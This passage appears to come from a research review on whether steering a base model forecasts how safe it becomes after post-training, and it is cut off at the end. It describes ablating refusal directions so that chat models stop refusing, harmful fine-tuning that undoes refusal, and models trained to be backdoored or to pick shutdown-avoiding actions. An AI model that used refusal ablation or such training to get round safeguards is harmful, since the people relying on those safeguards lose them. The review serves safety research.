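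Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO mostly moves activations along a single direction. Their argument starts from the choice of one token. Suppose that after "The family who moved in next door are", the preferred answer continues with "lovely" and the rejected one with a slur. The log-probability of a token is the dot product of the final activation $h$ with the token's output vector, minus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels that term and leaves

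$$\log p(\text{lovely}) - \log p(\text{slur}) = h \cdot (e_{\text{lovely}} - e_{\text{slur}}).$$

DPO's loss falls as this gap widens. If training could move $h$ directly, the quickest way to reduce the loss would be to push $h$ along $e_{\text{lovely}} - e_{\text{slur}}$, as a steering vector does.

But the direction depends on the pair of answers. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the identity is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ, since after that each answer continues from its own text. Using one direction for many pairs requires a further approximation. In practice, DPO also has to move $h$ by changing weights that affect many other texts.

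Toxicity may be a favourable case, because the rejected tokens have a lot in common. In one version of their edit, Yang and colleagues computed the direction as the average output vector of five swear words and insults minus that of five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "welcome". With the same settings as before, this reduced toxicity by 36% to 53% across the four models. So even ten words give a usable direction, although it may capture rude vocabulary much better than hostility.

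Raina and colleagues tested their claim on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained with DPO on two general datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They then measured how DPO had shifted the last layer's activation on each new prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity well above 0.9 with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

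This is strong evidence that DPO's shifts have a large part in common, but that part may not be what reduces toxicity. Suppose every shift combines a shared component of length 3 with a component of length 1 that varies by prompt and is at right angles to the shared one. Each shift's cosine with the average shift would be about 0.95, even if only the smaller component made the model avoid toxic text. The average shift can also be computed only after DPO, which is too late for a forecast. Raina and colleagues' main comparison uses that average, whereas a forecast would need a toxicity direction estimated from the base model alone.

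With general preference data, the common part may be largely style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) optimized a model for human preferences by training a small network to turn its interpretable features up or down. The network relied disproportionately on style and formatting features, and less on features for concepts such as honesty. If DPO works similarly, it could reduce toxicity as a side effect of moving the model towards the polished style of the preferred answers. In that case, it may have detoxified the Olmo models by moving them away from the style of 4chan posts.

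Preference training also seems to follow an ordinary steering direction more closely for some concepts than for others. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small additions to the attention weights of six instruction-tuned models, so that the models would express whatever concept a user named. They compared the resulting shifts in activations with difference-of-means directions for 150 concepts. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching the language or the output format, but less well for concepts that depend on context, such as how a text frames an argument.

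On the Olmo models, steering predicted DPO's effect better on ToxiGen, where most statements avoid slurs, than on RealToxicityPrompts, where much of the toxicity is crude. One might expect the opposite, because swearing is arguably more like a change of format, while polite prejudice is more like a way of framing an argument. The steering directions may have come from ToxiGen, however, so this result can't rule out that steering predicts DPO's effect better for crude toxicity.

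## Whether post-training keeps the direction found in the base model

A toxicity direction from a base model can help forecast an assistant's behaviour only if the assistant still uses it. Post-training could leave the direction unchanged, rotate it, or add a second mechanism alongside it, and steering the base model doesn't show which will happen. Researchers can check after post-training by estimating the direction in both models and using each model's direction to steer the other model. The most thorough comparison of this kind covers truthfulness and refusal, and it found opposite results for the two.

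### Truthfulness directions survive

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several base models with their post-trained versions. Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's instruct version of it, and an SFT model that other researchers had trained from the same base. They ran short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through each model and took the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements. The resulting directions had high cosine similarities across all three models.

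To test whether steering carries over too, they showed each model four worked examples and had it label a new statement TRUE or FALSE. They then tried to flip the label by steering. Let $P$ be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. For false statements, the intervention effect is

$$\frac{P_{\text{steered}} - P}{1 - P},$$

the fraction of the largest possible shift towards TRUE. If $P$ is −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.64, the effect is 0.8.

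Du and colleagues estimated each direction on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. In the instruct model, the base direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, depending on the test set, and the model's own direction 0.62 to 0.88. The base direction did slightly better on five of the six sets. The two directions' effects were just as close in the SFT model and in Mistral-7B. A probe trained on a base model's activations also labelled the instruct model's activations about as accurately as one trained on the instruct model itself, with differences of less than five percentage points.

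Post-training also left factual knowledge in the same places. Du and colleagues ran a false statement through a model, replaced one activation with the matching activation from a true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Maps showing where this worked correlated at about 0.98 or higher between the base and post-trained Llama models. Copying activations from a base model into its post-trained version nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

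These results support the forecast, but the task is narrow. The models only judged statements that someone else had written, and a model can still tell true statements from false ones while changing how often it writes false ones. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work on Llama-2 that found similar steering vectors in the base and chat models, but that work used multiple-choice questions, so it didn't test the models' own writing either.

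### Refusal directions mostly don't carry over

Refusal matters more for safety, and researchers have a well-tested way to find its direction in chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating this one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

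Du and colleagues estimated the same kind of direction in base models and tested it on the post-trained versions. They ablated directions for 100 harmful requests and added them for 100 harmless ones, counting a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no change | Harmful: own direction | Harmful: base direction | Harmless: no change | Harmless: own direction | Harmless: base direction |
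|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21 | 17 | same as own | 1 | 59 | same as own |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In the Llama instruct model, ablating its own refusal direction nearly eliminated refusals, while ablating the base model's direction hardly changed them. Results for Gemma were similar. The base and post-trained Llama directions also had very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, so a direction found in the base model is of limited use after post-training.

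Qwen is an exception. Ablating the base model's direction in the post-trained model lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as far as ablating the post-trained model's own direction did. Du and colleagues still count Qwen as a failure of transfer, which seems right for adding the direction but not for ablating it.

The SFT model also behaved oddly. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating that direction had no effect on its refusals of harmful ones. Adding the direction is therefore enough to trigger refusal in this model, but the model can refuse without it. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made the instruct model harder to push into refusing than the SFT model. They can't test this with their data because Meta's instruct model was not trained from that SFT model. The two were trained separately from the same base model and differ in much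 more than DPO.

Du and colleagues also found that ablating the SFT model's refusal direction from the instruct model lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, while adding the direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 98%. Two separate rounds of post-training had therefore produced refusal directions similar enough for one to work in the other model. Both rounds may have built on something in the base model that Du and colleagues' base direction missed. But they may also have used similar examples of assistants refusing.

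### Whether the base direction was any good to begin with

Before concluding that post-training changed the refusal direction, one should check that the direction estimated from the base model steers the base model itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so only partly. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but ablating it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 in 100 to 17 in 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The truthfulness direction, by contrast, steered the base model well.

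The low refusal rate probably made the direction hard to estimate. Suppose that refusing moves an activation by a distance $G$ along some axis, and that a model refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests and a share $q$ of harmless ones. The difference of means along that axis is then

$$(p - q)\,G.$$

With the rates in the table, this is $0.98G$ in the Llama instruct model and only $0.20G$ in the base model. Other differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as their subject matter, still contribute in full, so they make up a larger part of the base direction. Random error also matters more in the base model, because the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the gap. Du and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind in every model, but the base model would have needed about 24 times as many, or about 3,000, to match the instruct model's accuracy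 on this axis.

The refusal prompts also differed between models, whereas every model received the same text for truthfulness. The post-trained models received refusal requests in their official chat format, while the Llama base model received them after a plain "User:" label. Du and colleagues also took the Llama directions from different token positions. Some of the low cosine similarity may therefore come from the difference in format. The Qwen result fits this explanation, because the base version received the chat format and its direction carried over best under ablation.

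The list of refusal phrases is also a problem for base models because it includes "I don't", so a continuation such as "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal. Chat models usually use that phrase to decline, but base models may just be reproducing a common reply from internet forums. If many of a base model's counted refusals are admissions of ignorance, the direction computed from them will differ from the one an assistant uses to decline a request it could fulfil.

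Adding a direction is a weaker test than ablating it, because the added vectors may differ in size. Du and colleagues added the difference of means without rescaling it. If harmful and harmless requests were closer together in the Llama base model than in the instruct model, the base direction changed the instruct model's activations less than its own direction did. Ablation has no strength to set, so vector size can't explain the ablation result for Llama and Gemma, which is the result that most needs explaining.

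### Why transfer works better from chat models to base models

Du and colleagues extend earlier work in which three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. That work also found that a chat model's refusal direction could make its base model refuse more. In the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, ablating the direction removed most refusals. These results seem to contradict the low cosine similarities. The asymmetry is also puzzling, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever model one starts from.

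An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose activations have two axes, one for recognising a harmful request and one for refusing it, and the base and chat models both refuse whenever the second coordinate is high. Harmless requests average $(0, 0)$ in both models. Harmful requests average $(4, 0)$ in the base model, so the estimated direction is $(1, 0)$. In the chat model they average $(2, 10)$, so the direction is about $(0.20, 0.98)$. The cosine between these directions is only 0.20.

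Ablating the base direction turns the chat model's $(2, 10)$ into $(0, 10)$, and the model still refuses. Ablating the chat model's own direction gives $(0, 0)$, and it stops refusing. Pushing the base model along the chat direction raises its second coordinate, so it starts to refuse. Transfer therefore works only from the chat model to the base model, even though the refusal axis is identical in both. Post-training has changed only how strongly a harmful request moves the activations along that axis. The example is simplified, since the real base direction probably contains some refusal too. Adding it made the Llama base model refuse many harmless requests.

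If this is roughly what happens, a base model can contain the mechanism that post-training will use even when an experimenter has no good way to find it. An experimenter could get a fairer estimate of the direction by comparing harmful requests that the base model refused with equally harmful ones that it answered, because both groups would have similar subject matter. They could then check whether the new estimate was closer to the chat model's direction.

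Gemma fits this account less well. Its base version refuses in much the same style as its chat version, so a lack of refusals less convincingly explains why its base direction fails. Post-training may have changed something in Gemma. Refusal can also involve more than one direction, as Wang and colleagues found when they told models to refuse everything, so a base direction could capture a part that is no longer necessary for refusal in the chat model.

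Base models also differ in how many assistants' refusals their pretraining data contain. Developers pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 after ChatGPT's release, when the web already contained many such refusals. The earlier work also tested LLaMA-7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT. That base model refused about half of the harmful requests, often by claiming not to understand them, and ablating the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. Base models trained on assistants' refusals may therefore share more of an assistant's refusal mechanism. If so, a direction could carry over in one model family but not in another, even under identical post-training.

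### Recognising harm and refusing it

The two-axis example separates recognising harm from refusing, and there is some evidence that real models do too. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) draws on earlier work to describe three stages: early layers detect that a request is harmful, later layers combine this information along the refusal direction, and the last layers turn it into a written refusal.

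Zhong and Li studied the last stage by steering two chat models towards a compliant persona. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the responses were degenerate. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so the steering did not simply cancel refusal. Adding steering towards refusal at an early layer left the refusal rate near zero, but adding it at one late layer raised the rate to 43%, and at two, to 66%. They conclude that the persona prevents the model from expressing a refusal that earlier layers have computed.

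Zhong and Li's main evidence is weaker than it looks. Ablating the persona direction at the layer where they had just added it brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly undid their own addition. Ablating it two layers later brought refusals back to 85.9%, which is more informative, though it also removed much of what they had added. The experiment shows that something other than the refusal direction can decide whether a model refuses, but it gives less evidence about where that decision normally happens.

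A direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests can therefore represent different things in a base model and a chat model. The chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests, so its direction mixes recognition of harm with refusal. In the base model, which also recognises the harm but refuses far less often, the direction represents mostly recognition. Galeone and colleagues had a similar problem with their questions about invented things.

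For toxicity, this suggests that the forecast should work better when the assistant has to answer than when it can refuse. If a user asks an assistant to insult the family next door, the assistant can decline, and a test on toxic continuations doesn't measure refusal. If the user asks for a short story about the family, the assistant has to write one without slurs, so the base model's representation of toxicity is more likely to matter. In the larger models that Yang and colleagues studied, DPO lowered toxicity mostly through neurons that a probe from the base model could sort, and the study's prompts called for continuations instead of refusals.

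A developer checking a forecast should therefore score refusals separately from harmless answers. An assistant that declines every request about the neighbours would get a perfect toxicity score, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the base model's toxicity direction survived post-training.

### Honesty steering across the Olmo 3 stages

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of post-training caused a difference between them. For the Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute released checkpoints from each stage. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, tried to steer seven of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints towards and away from honesty. The method is more flexible than a fixed steering vector because it trains a small adjustment to the weights, using pairs of prompts that begin by telling the model that it is honest or dishonest.

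Clark tested each steered model on yes-or-no moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. The score rises when steering changes answers in the intended direction, and falls when it changes them in the wrong direction or affects answers to unrelated questions, such as the model's favourite colour. The base model scored 0.0. The table shows the later stages of two branches, one that trains the model to answer directly and one that trains it to reason at length first.

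| Stage | Direct answers: score | Direct answers: share changed | Reasoning: score | Reasoning: share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 9.6% |
| DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| Final model | 0.3 | 2.5% | 6.4 | 14.5% |

Clark suggests that training for safety reduces steerability while training for reasoning preserves it. The numbers are too small to support this with much confidence. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, and its results typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across random seeds. Scores near zero probably vary less than that, but the total decline in the direct-answer branch is only 1.5 points. The most consistent pattern is that scores fall after DPO in both branches, but confirming it would require several seeds per checkpoint.

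The base model probably scored zero because, as Clark explains, base models don't follow instructions well, and the method depends on the model reacting to being told that it is honest. The score is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a representation of honesty. Du and colleagues avoided this problem with worked examples, and their truthfulness direction steered the Llama base model well. The two studies don't contradict each other, because judging whether a statement is true is a different task from choosing honesty in a dilemma. But a developer who ran only Clark's test would have dismissed the base model because of the prompts.

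Even a reliable fall in steerability wouldn't count against the forecast. Clark's score is high only if steering can push the model both towards honesty and away from it, so a model that is hard to steer towards dishonesty gets a low score. The forecast is about how much harm post-training will remove, and a model may be hard to steer afterwards because the training worked.

### How training can keep the neurons and change the direction

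Many neurons combine to produce a direction in the residual stream, and the combination can change even if each neuron keeps its function. In the two-axis example, one neuron could write along the recognition axis and another along the refusal axis. The difference of means combines them in the amounts 4 and 0 in the base model, and 2 and 10 in the chat model. The two resulting directions are almost perpendicular, even though each neuron writes the same vector in both models.

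This is why Du and colleagues' result for refusal is compatible with a newer finding about neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of finetuned models with the same neurons in their base versions, and concluded that finetuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Researchers had deliberately trained unusual behaviours into the finetuned models. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output.

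If ordinary post-training works the same way, the base model limits what the assistant's representations can look like, which helps with the forecast. But a developer who knows that the neurons stay the same still doesn't know how strongly training will use each one. A tester who steers along a single direction in the base model measures one combination of neurons, and post-training may produce a different one.

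Finetuning for one odd behaviour may also be a poor guide to the much broader training that produces an assistant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. They warn that such models may not be realistic stand-ins for chat-trained ones. The reuse of neurons could be easier to see in them, or more complete, than after full post-training on millions of varied examples.

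Shone and Dunlap also looked at unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Medium, where the toxic neurons were still there after DPO.

### Whether a steering edit survives later training

A developer might try to keep a direction under control by building the steering into the weights before further training. This is possible with ablation, because editing the weights so that the layers cannot write a direction has the same effect as removing it while the model runs. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how long such edits last. They suppressed refusal in five instruction-tuned models and then finetuned the edited models in two ways. One was SFT on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions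 and answers. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences scores the answers.

| Model | Refusal rate before the edit | After the edit | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
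| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT but only 2% under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training methods, because the data and settings also differed. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, which SFT trains the model to imitate directly. RLHF used only the prompts from its dataset and discouraged harmful answers indirectly, through low scores.

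They also edited the same models to give shorter answers. This edit kept an average of 73% of its effect under SFT and all of it under RLHF. Glass and colleagues argue that an edit wears off when the training data counteract it, and few OpenOrca examples directly discourage short answers. Under SFT, however, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen and SOLAR also recovered the most refusal, so how well an edit lasts seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

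SFT and RLHF restored at most 0.79% of what the edit had removed from the weights, even in models that had started refusing again. Training had brought the behaviour back in another way. Checking the weights for a direction after training is therefore a poor test of whether it still controls the behaviour. A high cosine similarity between a base direction and a later one is also poor evidence of this. Du and colleagues' evidence on truthfulness is stronger because they steered the post-trained models and saw the answers change.

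Glass and colleagues' edited models had all learned to refuse before the edit, which may have made refusal easy to recover. General instruction data contain few toxic answers, so ordinary SFT would give a base model with toxicity ablated little training signal for relearning it, and the loss of 69% is probably too high for that case. But full post-training lasts much longer than the 1,024 SFT steps in this study. A developer who builds a toxicity edit into a base model would have to measure toxicity again after each stage.

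## Testing the forecast, and what base-model steering leaves out

A developer choosing between base models only needs to know whether the models that steer well usually become the safest assistants, not what post-training does to each direction. Researchers could test this by steering many base models, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing their steering scores with the safety of the resulting assistants. The comparisons on the Olmo models and on four unrelated models were too small to settle this, and several studies from 2026 suggest that safety also depends on things a steering score may miss.

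### What a proper test requires

The base models should have the same size, architecture and training length but different pretraining text, since developers usually have to choose between pretraining texts. Before post-training, testers steer each model and record the lowest harm score they can reach without losing more than a fixed amount of capability. They compare these scores rather than the drop in harm because the developer cares about how harmful the finished assistant is.

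Testers also need to choose the prompts, the cost limit, the method for finding a direction and the random-direction controls before they see the results. Such choices reversed the sign of the correlation in the four-model comparison, so anyone who makes them afterwards can find support for either conclusion.

Every model then goes through the same post-training, with the same examples and settings. Testers score the assistants for harm, count refusals separately, and rank the models by steering score and by final harm. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, the rank correlation across $n$ models (with no ties) is

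$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Even a high correlation would not justify steering if an easier method forecast the outcome equally well. The obvious alternatives are the model's harm score without steering, its score when the prompt asks for respectful text, and the accuracy of a probe. Prompting is a serious alternative because, on the Olmo models, it gave the 10% 4chan model a bigger lead on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen, as DPO did, while steering with matched side effects gave the opposite pattern.

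### How many base models the test needs

Suppose the true correlation between steering scores and final harm is $\rho$. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n \approx 3 + 1.06\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

models. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 1.06 from using ranks. For a correlation of 0.6, artanh is 0.693, the bracket is about 4.04, and the answer is 21 models.

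| True correlation | Base models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 50 |

The Olmo comparison had five mixtures with both steering and DPO results. Five models have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation drops to 0.9, and a result at least that extreme happens by chance 8.3% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would therefore be statistically significant.

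Noise raises these numbers because it weakens the observed correlation. Two models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds will differ somewhat in both steering score and final harm. If each score has a reliability of 0.8 (80% of its variance reflects real differences between mixtures), the observed correlation is about 0.8 times the true one, so a true correlation of 0.75 would look like 0.6. Training some mixtures twice would show how reliable the scores are, but two runs on one mixture don't count as two independent models.

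It is even harder to show that steering predicts final harm better than a simpler predictor, such as unsteered harm. Suppose steering correlates with final harm at 0.8, unsteered harm correlates with it at 0.6, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.6. A standard test of the difference would then need nearly 70 models. If unsteered harm correlated with final harm at only 0.3, about 18 models would be enough.

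*Alignment Pretraining* estimates that fully training one 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, so 70 such models would cost about $2.5 million. Seventy pretraining runs as short as those in the 4chan experiment would take less compute than training one of these larger models. A study that small is affordable, but its result might not hold for bigger models.

### What unsteered harm and probe accuracy can forecast

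*Alignment Pretraining* already provides data on one of the rivals. Its eleven base models have the same architecture but were trained on different text about AI systems. The researchers filtered such text out for some models and added synthetic documents about AIs that behave well or badly for others. They added these documents throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 50 billion tokens), or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. All eleven models then received the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in scenarios with two options, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

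| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs added in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
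| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Filtered, well-behaved AIs added throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Filtered, well-behaved AIs added in midtraining | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Filtered, well-behaved AIs added at the end | 2.8% | 11.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.82, so the base models' unsteered behaviour is a good forecast overall. With a sample of only eleven models, steering could hardly improve on it. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the six models whose training data included well-behaved AIs and the five whose data didn't. Among those six, the correlation is 0.03. A developer choosing between them would have learned almost nothing from their unsteered scores, even though their final misalignment ranged from 11.9% to 24.2%.

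Steering away from misalignment probably wouldn't have helped with that choice either, because all six base models already chose the misaligned action less than 10% of the time. A tester might learn more by steering them towards misalignment and measuring how strong the steering must be to produce the behaviour.

Steering can add more to the comparison between a model trained on ordinary web text and one trained with text about badly behaved AIs added throughout. The model that saw more bad behaviour was slightly worse before post-training and clearly better afterwards. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents, both base models chose the misaligned action about 40% of the time. After post-training, the rate was 29% for the model trained on ordinary text and 19% for the other. The base models' unsteered scores did not predict this difference. The paper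 suggests the same explanation as for the 4chan result, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

If so, the model with the extra bad examples should also have been easier to steer. The paper's evaluations measure only behaviour, but the researchers have released the models and suggest activation steering as one use for them. Anyone could check this by steering the two base models, without new pretraining. This would still be only one comparison, and the researchers could not afford to repeat their training runs with other seeds.

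The same kind of text had the opposite effect when it came late. Models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs only in midtraining or at the end were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. They were also trained on about a tenth as many of these documents, so timing may not be the only reason.

Probe accuracy was a poor forecast in a study that varied when safety text was introduced. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Training began with text that had passed a safety filter. The team then added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals, and in some versions attached a warning marker to harmful passages. They started these interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never, and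 gave every version the same instruction tuning.

Probes on the last layer separated safe from harmful text best when the safety material started at 0%. But under ordinary sampling, the models whose safety material started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. A developer choosing by probe accuracy would therefore have picked a different model. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, which fits the earlier evidence against heavy filtering.

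Sam and colleagues tested a way of controlling the models at inference time by filtering their outputs, rather than by steering activations. The method keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half with the highest model-assigned probability of being followed by the warning marker. With this method, the 0% start gave the safest results on ordinary harmful requests, although those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. The steering forecast would fail if steering produced the same pattern. The comparison with steering is loose, though, because the method depends on the warning marker, and the 0% models had been trained with it the longest.

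### Differences that appear only under further training

Two models can match on every test after SFT and still respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had seen about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. The copies differed only in the kind of text used for this extra training, which was general web text, filtered web text, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful situations, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then received the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback, as in the 4chan experiment.

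After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO then made both refuse less, because its data favored helpful answers. Averaged over three sets of requests and three seeds, refusal rates fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy. XSTest showed the largest gap, with drops of 51.9 and 35.7 points.

The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The copies reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. The safety text had to come last to have much effect. When the team trained copies on both filtered web text and safety text, DPO removed an average of 21 points of refusal if the safety text came second and 36 if it came first.

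A quick round of SFT, the obvious alternative to steering, would have missed this difference. It is unknown whether steering the base copies would have revealed it. The study's internal measurements cover one seed of the web and safety copies. DPO changed the weights of both by almost exactly the same amount, and projecting their activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate them. Those activations were measured after SFT, so they don't show how the base copies would have responded to an intervention.

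There is some reason to expect a response, because the safety copy had just been trained on many examples of harm and may have formed a clearer concept of it. But the effect that lasted through DPO was mainly a tendency to refuse. The safety copy also refused more borderline requests that were harmless, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. A base-model test on toxic continuations could therefore give both copies the same score and still measure toxicity correctly.

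The effect was also smaller for checkpoints that had trained on more tokens. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 500-million-token window is only 0.0125% of 4 trillion, and the team did not test a 1% window, which would be 40 billion tokens. Developers who use a large midtraining stage should therefore steer the model after that stage, since an earlier checkpoint hasn't been trained on the text that may matter most.

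### Whether harmful exposure makes safety easier to undo

The 4chan experiment did not measure how easily further training could make the models toxic again after DPO. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* for a more direct kind of harmful exposure. They finetuned Qwen1.5 models of three sizes on 1,000 harmful answers and then 1,000 safe ones, and finetuned other copies on only the safe answers. They then finetuned both groups on harmful answers and measured how often the models complied with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

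| Model | History | No new harmful examples | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Safe answers only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B | Harmful, then safe | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B | Safe answers only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 4B | Harmful, then safe | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B | Safe answers only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B | Harmful, then safe | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

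Models with the two histories behaved almost identically at first, but those with earlier harmful exposure became compliant faster. The gap is clearest in the 4B model after 200 examples, and it disappears by 800. For the 7B model, compliance after 200 examples varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so its 4-point gap could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also examined the models' activations before the final round of harmful training. They translated each activation from the middle and later layers into its 20 highest-ranked words, and another model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. While both 4B models were refusing, the one with the harmful history averaged 0.106 more such words per list, or about one extra word in every nine lists. They measured the finished model's activations, so the result doesn't show that steering the original base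 model would have predicted the relapse.

These results give reason for caution about adding toxic text to pretraining, but they don't show that 4chan text would have the same effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests is very different from including hostile posts among billions of ordinary tokens. The earlier and later harmful training also appear to have used the same 1,000 answers, so some of the faster relapse may come from relearning familiar text. A control group given extra harmless finetuning first would help isolate the effect of harmful content.

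Steering could give a misleading result here. Heavy exposure might give a model a clear harmful direction, which would make it look easy to steer, but might also make the behaviour easy to bring back. One could test this directly by finetuning the clean and 10% 4chan models on small amounts of toxic text after DPO and comparing how quickly their toxicity returns.

### Whether safety survives harmless finetuning

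Developers and users often finetune assistants for ordinary purposes, so forecasts should also hold after harmless training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the differences between the assistants persisted after harmless training on about 1.9 million conversations with multiple-choice questions and Python problems.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that some kinds of safety survive this better than others. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some models, about a tenth of the training documents contained a short first-person comment judging the text by a written set of values. One model was trained on these comments from the start and another only in midtraining. They also trained two models for comparison, an ordinary one and one that learned nothing from predicting harmful documents. All the models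 then went through the same SFT.

The versions with comments from the start followed the written values best and made the fewest risky choices in moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the version with comments throughout pretraining beat the midtraining version by about 19 percentage points and the ordinary model by about 18. Comments in midtraining were enough for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

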